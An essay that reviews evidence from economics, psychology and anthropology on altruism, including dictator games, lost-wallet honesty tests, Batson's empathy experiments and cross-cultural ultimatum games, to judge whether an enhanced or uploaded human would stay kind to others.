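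Some philosophers hope that humanity will undertake a *long reflection*. Civilisation would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years, possibly with enhanced minds, working out what is ultimately valuable before it did anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes this description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. *How long is the long reflection?* (Torges, 2026) reports that some people in the field now think AI could shorten the reflection to months or weeks.

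Torges accepts that AI can greatly speed up *learning* (getting more accurate beliefs), but he doubts that it can do the same for *becoming* (changing what one values). If an AI simulated him reflecting for ages and reported that he would end up caring about a certain crystal above all else, or lose his desire for revenge, hearing this wouldn't make him love the crystal or forgive anyone. He would have to go through the reflection himself, and he thinks that takes about as long as a human life.

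An uploaded person running at high speed could finish a long process of reflection within weeks, but the friends and critics who might have corrected her would have time for only a few conversations with her.

She would also have to be careful about advice. In a note to the essay, which Forethought published in its newsletter, Torges imagines a man who would grow cynical if an AI predicted that he would, or generous if it predicted generosity. Either prediction would come true if made, so an adviser who chose between them would be choosing his values for him.

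Some of the arguments she would come across are *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which start from the idea that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people to reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, warn that these arguments call for drastic revisions to human values, and suggest that similar arguments might drastically change an AI's values too. The upload might use one to get rid of her favouritism towards her family, then notice that it applies equally to her sympathy for strangers.

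### Changes that nobody chose

Reflection at least starts from the person's own values, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) is concerned about changes that come from the engineering. Engineers building an upload would copy as much of the brain as they could and fill in the rest by trial and error, especially in the deep structures that are hardest to model. This process would replace the years of life among other people that shape those details in an ordinary child.

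Suppose the scan leaves 20 settings in the motivational circuits undetermined, each with two possible positions, and none of them affects how well the upload reasons. More than a million possible minds would then pass the engineers' intelligence tests, and only one would be the dispatcher. The engineers could also test for kindness, but a mind that wanted them to finish their work would have a strong reason to act kindly whether or not it was kind.

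The LessWrong post *Value drift threat models* makes a similar point about deliberate enhancement. Its author expects that anyone who tried to make him superintelligent without caring much about his values would probably destroy more of them than if he had an explicitly defined goal. Human values are spread across habits, feelings and half-formed opinions, so engineers can't isolate and preserve them while improving everything else. Habryka's condition that the enhancement be cautious is therefore very important. The questioner proposed rewarding an upload for higher IQ, which puts no direct pressure on the upload to remain kind.

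Genetic methods avoid this problem, but tsvibt still doesn't want to go beyond seven standard deviations, since changing the process that creates humans carries many risks. According to a commenter on *Value drift threat models*, a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to cause drift, even without any tampering with the brain. A person in a strange new situation has to extend her old values to cover it, and she may do so in ways she would have rejected before. A child who could outthink every adult she met would be in such a situation from an early age.

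More intelligence could also help protect human values. tsvibt points out that values depend on understanding, so people who understand more may work out better values. The upload could also keep a copy of her original self to veto changes, but the copy couldn't tell many improvements from corruption. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how one would explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE, and the gap in understanding between the upload and her copy could soon be much wider than the one between that priest and us.

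### Motives that the budget leaves out

The dispatcher's budget records whom she spends money on. It leaves out motives that cost her little money today, that don't concern anyone's welfare, or that affect how she pursues what she wants.

Boredom is probably one reason selfish desires saturate, since people tire of what they already have. An uploaded person who removed her capacity for boredom could enjoy the same afternoon forever. If she wanted only that afternoon, she would need one computer and leave the rest of the universe to others, but if she wanted as many such afternoons as possible, her desire for resources would never saturate.

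Curiosity might lead an upload to keep eight billion people around because they are interesting, but it might also lead her to experiment on them, or to neglect them once she had invented more interesting minds. The effects of loyalty are just as hard to predict, because they depend on whom she is loyal to. If she were loyal to humanity, as Habryka tries to be, she would protect people she had no personal affection for, but if she were loyal to the company that scanned her, she might help it rule them.

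Ideology and religion are easy to mistake for altruism, since donating to a malaria charity and donating to a holy war both count as giving. An entirely unselfish person might bring about Alexander's example of religious morality taken to its extreme, in which everyone spends all their time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise.

Religion could also restrain an upload when nothing else does. People have reason to fear her because nobody could catch or punish her, but a believer thinks God sees every theft and can punish anyone. In the earlier calculation about the $500, her *p* would stay at 1 however clever she became, and her *L* would be enormous. Her belief protects people only if her God forbids harming them and her faith survives centuries of thought.

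People spend little on spite because most ways of acting on it are illegal or expensive. A powerful upload would face neither obstacle, and harm is usually easier to do than good. As tsvibt observes, anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but only someone with a lot of knowledge can make the patient better by doing so. If a unit of resources could do a hundred times as much harm as good, then acting on a grudge one tenth as strong as her benevolence would give the upload ten times as much satisfaction per unit as acting on the benevolence. An ordinary grudge ends when one of the two people dies, but an upload could keep both herself and her enemy alive. Torges suggests that reflection might remove a thirst for revenge, but an upload who is enjoying her revenge has little reason to start reflecting on it.

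## Experiments on giving, honesty and motive

The dispatcher's spending depends on her bills, her family and what the neighbours think, as well as on what she cares about. Experimenters try to remove those pressures by giving a participant money that she may share with a person she will never meet, and making sure nobody can reward or punish her for her choice. The sums are small and the situation is odd, but it is about as close as researchers can get to the upload's position.

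### Sharing money with a stranger

In the *dictator game*, one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. A purely selfish dictator keeps everything. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments, covering over 20,000 decisions. Dictators gave away about 28% on average. Around 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The 64% who gave something gave about 44% on average, so the overall average describes neither givers nor non-givers well.

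How much dictators gave depended heavily on context. They gave more to recipients who seemed to deserve it, such as charities, and less when they had earned the money themselves. Older people gave more than students, who make up most of the subjects.

The average of 28% is about nine times the share of her budget that the dispatcher gives to strangers. But she earned her salary, and nobody hands her $10 each month and asks how much of it a stranger should get.

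The game also leaves out partial concern, because the recipient is normally a stranger. *What can we learn about human nature from interacting with strangers* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 3,000 people divided imaginary money with one of sixteen partners, including a mother, a friend and a stranger. The partners fell into clusters, such as loved ones, companions and people one deals with by contract. A partner's cluster predicted how people divided the money, even after allowing for how close they felt to the partner.

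Experiments with imaginary money may hide some of the differences between people. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, found similar average gifts whether or not the £1 was real, but the hypothetical gifts clustered more closely around an even split. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with £5, according to the published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026).

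### When dictators can take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) compared four versions of the dictator game. He gave each player $5 and the dictator another $5. In the ordinary version, dictators could give away up to $5. In the second, they could also take $1 from the other player, and in the third, up to $5. In the fourth, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity.

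| What the dictator could do | Number of dictators | Share who gave something | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | Gave $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | Gave $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | Took $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, all money earned | 47 | 6% | Took $1.00 |

The second row is evidence against treating these gifts as a measure of altruism. Someone who would rather give a dollar than keep it should still prefer giving when they could also take a dollar, because the new option doesn't make the gift cost more or help less. Yet giving fell by half. It seems that many dictators in the ordinary game gave because keeping everything was the meanest option available, and that keeping everything looked acceptable once they could take money instead.

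Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found a similar reversal and thought the generosity was probably an artefact of subjects guessing what the experiment called for. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of letting dictators take. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked it in 2014 and confirmed most of his results, but found that the option to take substantially reduced giving.

In every version of List's experiment, many subjects stopped short of the most selfish choice. When both players had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took, although they could have taken $5 from a stranger who would never know who they were. This is more reassuring for ordinary people than the figures on giving, because a powerful ruler who leaves strangers alone may do little to help them but lets them survive.

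But this restraint depended on how people saw the other player's money. When nobody had worked for it, the typical dictator took $4.50 of a possible $5. An upload would be very good at finding reasons to think that other people had no real claim to what they owned, and if she decided this was true, she might behave like those dictators.

List interprets the results as evidence that behaving selfishly has a *moral cost*, which is much the same as *c*, the value that the dispatcher places on not wronging someone. Nearly twice as many of his subjects took $5 when they were allowed to as took $1 when that was the most they could take. We would expect this if each person's *c* is a fixed amount, because a larger gain exceeds more people's *c*.

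### People who didn't know they were in an experiment

Subjects in a laboratory know that somebody is studying them, even if the experimenter can't tell who gave what. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this by running a dictator game at bus stops in Las Vegas. A man working for the experimenters pretended to be hurrying to the airport and offered a person waiting alone $20 in casino chips, which he said he had no time to use. A second man working for them stood nearby with his back turned, talking on the phone. In one version the first man added that the subject could "split it with that guy however you want".

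None of the 60 people in these two versions shared a chip, as the psychologist Robert Kurzban recounts in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* If even 5% of people were inclined to share in that situation, the chance that none of the 60 would share is less than one in twenty.

Winking and Mizer also approached people at the same bus stops and openly asked them to take part in a study. They gave each person the same chips, two envelopes marked "keep" and "give", and fake chips to disguise the weight, so that the researcher couldn't tell how anyone had divided the real ones. Most of these people shared, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016). Kurzban concluded that, if the method is sound, people gave only because they knew they were in an experiment.

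A commenter at Decision Science News thought this gave the experiment too much credit, because a laboratory recipient has turned up for the same session and is introduced by the experimenter as the other party, while the recipient at the bus stop was just a man on the phone. Commenters on LessWrong's *Are all dictator game results artifacts* added that people dislike starting conversations with strangers, which could be enough to stop them offering chips. These are reasonable objections, but an upload's relation to most of humanity would be more like the one at the bus stop, since nobody will introduce eight billion people to her as partners waiting for their share.

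A Dutch experiment had a very different result. In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) slipped transparent envelopes through people's doors in Tilburg, as if the postman had made a mistake. Each contained €10 and a thank-you card for a university volunteer who lived elsewhere. Half of the people sent the envelope on, though they had to walk to a postbox and could have kept the money without anyone knowing. Students and citizens who knew they were in an experiment returned such envelopes at similar rates. With only 40 people in each group, he could have missed a fairly large difference, but not a fall to zero.

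Ownership is the likeliest explanation for the different results in Tilburg and Las Vegas. The euros belonged to a named volunteer, while the chips belonged to whoever accepted them. List's subjects also mostly left earned money alone and took unearned money. Many people apparently have a fairly strong reluctance to take what belongs to someone else, and a much weaker desire to share a windfall with others.

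Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023) had the same people play several versions of the dictator game and then face two real situations outside the laboratory. The games predicted real behaviour much better as the experimenters built in more of the context of those situations, but nobody knows enough about an upload's context to build it into a game.

### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test of honesty so far. Research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at the counters of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant said he had found the wallet in the street and was in a hurry, then left without giving his name. The wallets were transparent cases holding a key, a grocery list and three business cards with an email address. Some also held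 the local equivalent of $13.45.

Employees reported wallets more often when there was more money in them, the opposite of what we would expect if people weighed the money against a fixed conscience. They reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. In those three countries combined, employees reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

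Fear of punishment doesn't explain the pattern. Security cameras, onlookers and differences in American states' lost-property laws didn't meaningfully change how much the money affected reporting rates. When the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there, so employees weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash. Surveys gave no sign that people expected a bigger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

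Cohn and colleagues attribute the result to concern for the owner and to *theft aversion*, their term for reluctance to see oneself as a thief. To isolate concern for the owner, they left the key out of some wallets, since a key is valuable to its owner but useless to anyone else. Including the key raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. In surveys, people rated keeping a wallet as more like stealing when it contained more money, but the key made no reliable difference to their ratings.

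A simplified version of their model shows why they need both. Let *G* be the money in the wallet, *K* the value of the key to its owner and *e* the trouble of writing an email. Let *w* be the weight the finder puts on the owner's losses compared with her own, and *t* the cost to her self-image of each dollar she keeps. She reports the wallet if

*w* × (*G* + *K*) + *t* × *G* > *G* + *e*,

which is the same as

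*w* × *K* + (*w* + *t* − 1) × *G* > *e*.

More money makes her more honest only if *w* + *t* is greater than 1. People usually care less about a stranger's dollar than about their own, so *w* is below 1 and altruism alone can't produce the effect. If she values the owner's dollar at 20 cents, the damage to her self-image from keeping it has to bother her more than losing 80 cents would.

In this model, her *c*, the left side of the first inequality, grows in proportion to the temptation, as an upload's conscience would have to. If it did so at every scale, she would be no more likely to steal a continent than a wallet. The evidence for this stops at $94.15 and comes from people at work in public buildings. Anyone can afford to be honest about $94, so the evidence doesn't show whether people would refuse a sum that would change their lives.

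Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* raises the further doubt that the employee may have been honest because the assistant, who had apparently chosen to hand the wallet in, set an example. This might also explain some of the effect of the money, since handing in $94 sets a more impressive example than handing in a grocery list.

Theft aversion also protects people only from acts that feel like theft to the person committing them. A ruler who believes he is liberating a province can take it without thinking of himself as a thief. The upload could get what she wanted in many ways that no existing word for wrongdoing quite fits, and she could edit her self-image if doing so bothered her.

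The researchers also asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results. On average they expected 73% of the empty wallets to be returned, 65% of those with $13.45 and 55% of those with $94.15. Academic economists predicted 69%, 69% and 66%. The public were too optimistic about empty wallets, judging by the pooled rate for the three countries, and too pessimistic about full ones. Their worst mistake was to expect returns to fall as the amount of money increased, when in fact they rose. Anyone who forecasts an upload's behaviour from that of ordinary people also has to guess how behaviour changes as the stakes rise.

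### Helping Elaine, or leaving

A person can return a wallet for its owner's sake or for her own self-respect, and the difference matters if she can edit her own mind. Batson's experiments address that difference more directly. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, he describes *empathic concern* as emotion, such as sympathy, felt on behalf of someone in need. He hypothesizes that it makes people want to help for the other person's sake. To test the main rival explanation, that people help only to end their own discomfort, he gave some subjects an easy way to leave.

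In the best-known experiment, from 1981, student volunteers watched a recording of an actress pretending to receive electric shocks. They believed they were watching another student, Elaine, on live television. Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the volunteer to consider taking her place. If they refused, some volunteers would have to keep watching, while others could go home.

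Batson and his colleagues varied empathy by showing each volunteer a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers showed values and interests very similar to the volunteer's own for half the group, and very different for the other half. The table shows the share who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Elaine seems different (low empathy) | Elaine seems similar (high empathy) |
|---|---|---|
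| Hard to escape | 64% | 82% |
| Easy to escape | 18% | 91% |

When Elaine seemed different from them, most volunteers left if they could, which is what we would expect if they only wanted to stop feeling bad. When she seemed similar, being free to leave made no noticeable difference. Each group had only 11 people, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other experiments with the same pattern, using different victims and ways out. The exception was an experiment in which volunteers who helped would have to take shocks that were "clearly painful but not harmful", and even the high-empathy group tended to leave when they could. Their concern for Elaine may have been real, but it was too weak to make them accept much pain.

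One objection is that leaving the room doesn't end the distress if you go on thinking about Elaine. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by leading some people to expect that they would easily stop thinking about the victim. High-empathy subjects still helped. This is the closest anyone has come to testing an upload who could delete the memory of someone she had let down, and the result is encouraging.

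Batson's team reduced the share of participants who helped a stranger from 91% to 18% by changing her questionnaire answers so that she seemed less like them. These participants were free to stop watching her suffer. An upload would have less in common with ordinary people than any two students have with each other, and she could also stop watching them whenever she liked. Unless something kept up her empathy, the 18% figure would apply to her.

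### Cialdini's explanations and the replies

The psychologist Robert Cialdini offered two rival accounts. In the first, empathy with someone in trouble makes people sad, and they help because helping cheers them up. EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy* calls this the negative state relief explanation. It differs from the desire to escape, because leaving may end the unpleasant sight but doesn't lift people's mood as a good deed does. In 1987, Cialdini and his colleagues tested the explanation by giving people a pill and telling them it would keep their mood from changing for a while. People who felt empathy but thought that nothing could cheer them up helped less. Batson's group replied in 1989 with an experiment in which some people expected something else to improve their mood soon. They didn't need to help to feel better, but those with high empathy still helped about as much as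 high-empathy people who expected no such improvement.

In *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), Batson's group tested whether people help because they look forward to sharing the victim's relief. They told people that someone in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of having improved, then offered them news of her. If people wanted to share her happiness, they should have been keener to hear the news when it was likely to be good, but the results didn't follow that pattern. Another experiment, in which some potential helpers knew that they would never learn how the victim got on, didn't support the explanation either.

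Cialdini's second account, from 1997, is that empathy blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person, so helping them is partly helping oneself. He and his colleagues asked people to pick the pair of overlapping circles that best represented their relationship with the person in need, and to rate how readily they would call the two of them "we". These ratings predicted helping, and once the researchers controlled for them, empathy no longer did. Batson's group pointed out problems with the method and ran two experiments that avoided these problems, in which empathy clearly affected helping.

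The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether the circles measure anything that would make helping selfish. If Sophia saves at 30 for her retirement at 70, she is looking after herself, because she will be the same person then. But nobody who picks two overlapping circles to show how close she feels to Elaine believes that she is Elaine. Uploads might be a harder case, because when an upload gives half of her computers to a copy of herself, it isn't clear whether she has been generous.

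Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, judged that the evidence up to then impressively supported the view that empathy produces altruism. That still seems right, with some reservations. The samples were small, and although McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed in 2018 with 680 people that empathy and helping go together, their result doesn't show why. Batson's team also took care to convince participants that nobody would know if they refused to help, but a believer might still have helped for the selfish reason of avoiding divine punishment. According to the Encyclopedia, nobody has systematically tested this possibility.

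To predict how an upload would behave, it is enough to know that some people sometimes want a stranger's good for the stranger's sake. Batson's work makes this likely. It can't show how large a part such concern plays in ordinary life, because he induced empathy in the laboratory, for one victim at a time, when helping was easy.

### Warm glow

Economists use a related idea, *warm glow*, which is the pleasure people get from the act of giving, apart from any good the gift does. James Andreoni, who introduced the term into economics around 1990, used it to explain why people keep donating to causes that others already fund. Suppose the dispatcher gives $2,000 a year to the malaria charity, and the government then taxes her another $500 and gives it to the same charity. If she cares only about how much the charity receives, she will cut her own gift to $1,500, which leaves both her and the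 charity where they were. If she gives for the warm glow, she will cut it by less, because paying tax doesn't give her that pleasure.

In 2008, Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman tested whether people would donate to a charity even if their gifts didn't increase the total it received. They told subjects that the experimenters would reduce their own contribution by the amount each subject gave. More than half of the subjects still gave, and the average donation was about 20% of their money. Some may have misunderstood or wanted to save the experimenters money, but it is hard to see those gifts as concern for the people the charity helps.

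Warm glow, the pleasure of having given, probably explains why people rarely give a charity a larger share of their income when they learn that it does more good than they thought. The pleasure is much the same whether the money saves one child or ten. It may also saturate, as other pleasures do, and if so, the saturation argument gives no reason to expect that a vast fortune would raise the dispatcher's giving from 3% to 99%.

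An upload who gave to others because it felt good could edit her brain to get the same feeling without giving. Likewise, an upload who rescued piglets for her own peace of mind, as Lincoln reportedly said he did, could edit her brain to have that peace of mind without rescuing them.

### Kinds of people

Engel's averages combine people who keep everything with people who give everything, and several economists have tried to sort them into types. In 2002, Andreoni and John Miller had 176 students play a series of dictator games in which the value of a token to each player varied. For example, a token might be worth one point if the student kept it and three if she gave it away, or the reverse. Nearly all of the students chose consistently, as if each had a stable set of preferences. About 47% were closest to pure selfishness, though only 23% of all the students were selfish without exception.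 Another 30% were closest to equalizing the two players' payoffs, and 22% to maximizing the total, which meant giving tokens to whichever player would get more points from them.

In 2019, Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk reported on a larger set of choices by Swiss students. They used a statistical model to identify groups instead of defining them in advance, and no purely selfish group emerged. About 40% of the students were strong altruists, who would pay roughly 85 cents to give a dollar to someone poorer than themselves. About 50% were moderate altruists, who would pay roughly 15 cents. The other 10% were selfish when they were ahead and would pay to make the other person poorer when they were behind.

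These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Andreoni and Miller never let their students give someone a dollar for as little as 15 cents, so a moderate altruist who would give only at that price would have looked selfish. In a recent review, Fehr and Gary Charness conclude that a large majority of people have some concern for others' payoffs or for fairness. But people who value another person's dollar at only 15 cents could still have household budgets like those Barnett cites.

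Bruhin and his colleagues also found that all three groups cared more about the other person's payoff when they were ahead than when they were behind. The upload will always be ahead, so if this carries over to her, she should be kinder than the dispatcher was among equals, and the envious 10% would become merely indifferent to other people. This is a large extrapolation from a game in which the richer player was ahead by a few francs.

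In 2013, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West objected to inferring social motives from another kind of experiment, the *public goods game*. Each member of a group decides how many coins to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. If four people play and the experimenter doubles the pot, each coin a player puts in returns half a coin to her, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Real players typically put in about half their coins at first and less later. Burton-Chellew and West had some people play the same game without knowing that anybody else was involved. These people thought they were putting coins into a box that paid out according to an unknown rule. They contributed about as much as ordinary players, and their contributions fell in a similar way.

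Someone who doesn't know that other players exist can't be cooperating with them, so much of what economists had counted as cooperation may have been confusion about how to make money. Some of it may still have been cooperation, since people can make the same choice for different reasons. The objection is also weaker against the dictator game, which is so simple that Stoop rules out confusion, and it doesn't apply to the wallet experiments.

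Broad categories such as sex are not much help in telling more generous people from less generous ones. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) pooled data on 15,016 people and found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men, a small difference compared with the spread within each sex.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

People who donate a kidney to a stranger are at the altruistic end of the range. They accept surgery, weeks of recovery and a small risk of death, usually without having met the recipient. Only a few hundred Americans do this in a typical year. The psychologist Abigail Marsh has studied them because strategic cooperation explains so little of what they do.

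In 2014 Marsh and her colleagues compared 19 donors with 20 similar non-donors. On average, the donors' right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear, was larger and reacted more strongly to frightened faces. In people with psychopathic traits, it tends to be smaller than average and to react less. Marsh suspects that the capacity to care about others varies continuously, with psychopaths near one end and these donors near the other. The samples are small, and because the scans were taken after the donation, they can't establish that the brain differences led people to donate.

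A later experiment by her group bears more directly on partial concern and impartial altruism. They asked people to imagine the 100 people closest to them, ranked from 1 for the closest to 100 for someone they hardly knew, and to say how much money they would give up to benefit the person at various ranks. Psychologists call the usual decline *social discounting* and describe it with the formula

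*v* = *V*/(1 + *kN*),

where *v* is what the person would give up for someone at rank *N*, *V* is what she would give up for someone at no distance at all, and *k* measures how fast her concern falls off. If *k* is 0.05, a person at rank 5 gets 80% of the full amount and a person at rank 100 gets 17%. If *k* is 0.01, they get 95% and 50%. (Both rates are invented.) The kidney donors were about as generous as other people towards those closest to them, but their generosity declined much less with distance.

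So they don't seem to love their families less to love strangers more. This suggests that a person's partial concern can extend far beyond their family, as Batson speculated when he traced concern for strangers to parental care. For most people it doesn't extend that far, and we can't infer the dispatcher's *k* from her school fees.

### A thin layer, or an average of different people

"Mostly self-interested with a thin layer of altruism" fairly describes how a rich society spends its money, but it fits individuals less well. In the dictator game, over a third of people give nothing and the rest give nearly half. The Swiss students also differed widely in what they would pay to help someone. The word "layer" is misleading too, because many people who would never share their chips at a bus stop will go out of their way to return a stranger's wallet.

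The average person would be a reasonable guide to how billions of enhanced people used their combined resources, but if only one person is enhanced, almost everything depends on who she is. Suppose that 10% of people are indifferent to others when they are ahead, as among the Swiss students, and that a company picks people to enhance at random. If it enhances one person, there is a 10% chance that the most powerful being in the world is indifferent to everyone else. If it enhances five, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is indifferent, and with twenty the chance is 88%. But an indifferent person who is one of twenty is much less dangerous than one who is the only enhanced person, provided that the other nineteen are able and willing to restrain her.

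The company would not pick at random. The first uploads might be people who, like kidney donors, volunteer for something frightening because it could help others, or people who badly want power. The company could easily have candidates play a dictator game to select for kindness, but those who wanted power would know what the game was for. The employees who received Cohn's wallets didn't know they were being tested, and the company would likewise have to observe people before they knew they were candidates.

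## Anthropology: how generosity varies between societies

Nearly all the people in the experiments so far lived in rich, commercial countries. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* that more than nine in ten of the people in the dictator games Engel pooled were Westerners. If people everywhere care about strangers roughly as much as the dispatcher does, a company could scan a whale hunter or a cattle herder instead and get a similar upload. But if the dispatcher learned that concern from her society, the baseline depends on where the company looks for volunteers, and an upload who has left every human society might not keep it.

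### Offers that the other player can refuse

Anthropologists have mostly used the *ultimatum game* to compare societies. One player, the proposer, offers a share of a sum of money to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If he refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. Students usually offer 40–45%, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

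A proposer may make a high offer out of prudence rather than kindness. Suppose she has $10, is sure that the responder will accept $4, and thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he will accept $1. Offering $4 leaves her with $6 for certain, and offering $1 leaves her with $6 on average, so a selfish proposer who dislikes risk would offer $4.

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered far less than students did. To check whether this was a fluke, twelve field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually with a day's wages or more at stake. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) gave the first results, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller account. Average offers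 ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly three fifths.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Sharing in ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20, all invented by the researcher | Whaling crews divide each catch by fixed rules |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their meat for the whole camp to share |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a gift puts a person in the giver's debt |
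| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | Little sharing outside the family |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat widely but often reluctantly |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation outside the family |

The people of Lamalera hunt whales in large canoes with crews of a dozen or more. When a crew brings in a catch, one person cuts it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. In the game, 63% of proposers offered exactly half, and most of the rest offered more. The stake was worth about ten days' wages, so proposers may have treated it the way they treat a whale catch. Machiguenga families, by contrast, produce nearly everything they need themselves. Until recently they didn't have personal names, presumably because they seldom had to mention anyone outside the family. Their most common offer was 15%, and responders almost always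 accepted.

In the ultimatum game, the Au of Papua New Guinea refused generous offers about as readily as low ones. In their villages, a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at any time, so people often turn such gifts down. Someone who saw only the refusals might mistake them for spite.

The most useful comparison for predicting an upload's behavior is between these ultimatum offers and what people gave in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Researchers ran both games in three of the societies. The Tsimane gave 32% as dictators, or 86% of their average ultimatum offer. The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, gave 31%, or 70% of theirs, and the Hadza gave 20%, or 60%. All three groups gave less when the recipient had no power over them, but few people or none gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

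### Trade, religion and the size of the community

Henrich and his colleagues scored each society on two things. One was how much people gained by working with others outside their immediate family. The other combined trade with the size of settlements and of political units. The average offer, as a percentage, was then roughly

26.1 + 2.1 × (gains from cooperation) + 1.2 × (market integration).

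Lamalera scored 7 and 9, so the formula predicts 52%, and the actual figure was 57%. The Machiguenga scored 1 and 4.5, so it predicts 34%, and the actual figure was 26%. The formula ranks the two societies correctly but understates the difference between them. Two such scores explained 68% of the variation between societies in the first report and 47% in the second. The scores were rough, since they came from fieldworkers standing in a line and swapping places until each agreed that their society belonged between its neighbours.

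For a second round, the team replaced ten of the societies and used a better measure of trade, the share of a household's calories that it buys. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* by Henrich and colleagues (2010) reports the results from 2,148 people. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 25% to 51%, and average dictator gifts from 26% to 47%. Dictator gifts were about 3.4 percentage points higher in communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their calories. Personal income and wealth made no clear difference to those gifts.

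Christians and Muslims also gave more than people who followed a local religion or none. But nearly nine in ten participants were Christian or Muslim, and the link between religion and offers disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between continents. Community size was linked to punishment rather than giving. The statistical model predicts that most people in a community of 50 would accept any offer, while the most common policy in a community of 5,000 would be to refuse anything less than half.

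Henrich and colleagues argue from these results that instincts that evolved in small groups, where a stranger might well turn up again, can't fully explain why people are kind to strangers. If those instincts were the whole explanation, people who still live in small groups should be at least as fair to an anonymous partner as city dwellers are, but they are generally less fair. The researchers think that rules for treating strangers fairly spread over the last ten thousand years because they made trade and large settlements possible, and that people come to value these rules for their own sake.

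If they are right, the dispatcher learned part of her concern for strangers from a society that depended on it. She might keep it as an upload, as people often keep the manners they grew up with. But if Barnett is right that people's principles eventually change to suit their situation, she might lose it once she no longer needed to trade.

The evidence that trade makes people fairer is weaker than the correlation suggests. Fair-minded people may find it easier to trade, and Henrich and colleagues say they cannot tell which came first. The correlation is also mostly absent within societies. People in Tsimane villages close to the market town offered no more than those in remote villages, and in six groups people who worked for wages offered no more than those who didn't. The Au buy only about 1% of their calories, yet they make fairly high offers.

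Living among more people does not reliably make people more generous either. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, ran a donation game with 501 people in 17 communities in northwestern China, from villages to large cities. People in small, stable communities gave more. The researchers had expected this, because a good reputation matters more where everybody knows everybody.

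It is also not entirely clear what the games measure. Banknotes and an unnamed partner may remind people of shopping, and people who rarely shop may have no norm to apply. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari give little in dictator games but share constantly in daily life. Polly Wiessner, who ran the games there, described them as taking place in "a social and cultural vacuum". Even if the games badly understate how generous the Ju/'hoansi are, they may still be relevant to an upload, who would be in a similar vacuum.

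### A well, a feast and a lot of beer

In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking (2008) tested whether the games predict how people act in everyday life by comparing Tsimane villagers' choices in them with their behavior at home. The Tsimane were well suited to this test because so much of their life takes place in the open, where researchers can record it.

In one village, the researchers bought concrete so that residents could finish an abandoned well. Anyone could use the water, whether or not they had helped to dig. Of the 41 men who could have worked, 19 did so at least once, and about eight worked on a typical day. The number of days a man worked had no detectable relation to his offers in the dictator or ultimatum game, even after the researchers allowed for how far he lived from the well.

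Researchers also recorded who shared food, visited others, and brewed or drank beer. In another village, a priest asked everyone to bring food to a feast after Sunday service. Ten of the 85 households helped, and people from 34 households came to eat. The helpers hadn't been noticeably more generous in an earlier game.

Out of some twenty comparisons between game play and daily conduct, two suggested a link. People who shared more food made higher offers in the ultimatum game, and people who drank more of their neighbours' beer gave less in the dictator game. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some samples had as few as nine people, so a weak link could easily have gone undetected. But Gurven and Winking calculated that if the link were strong, nearly all of their tests should have detected it.

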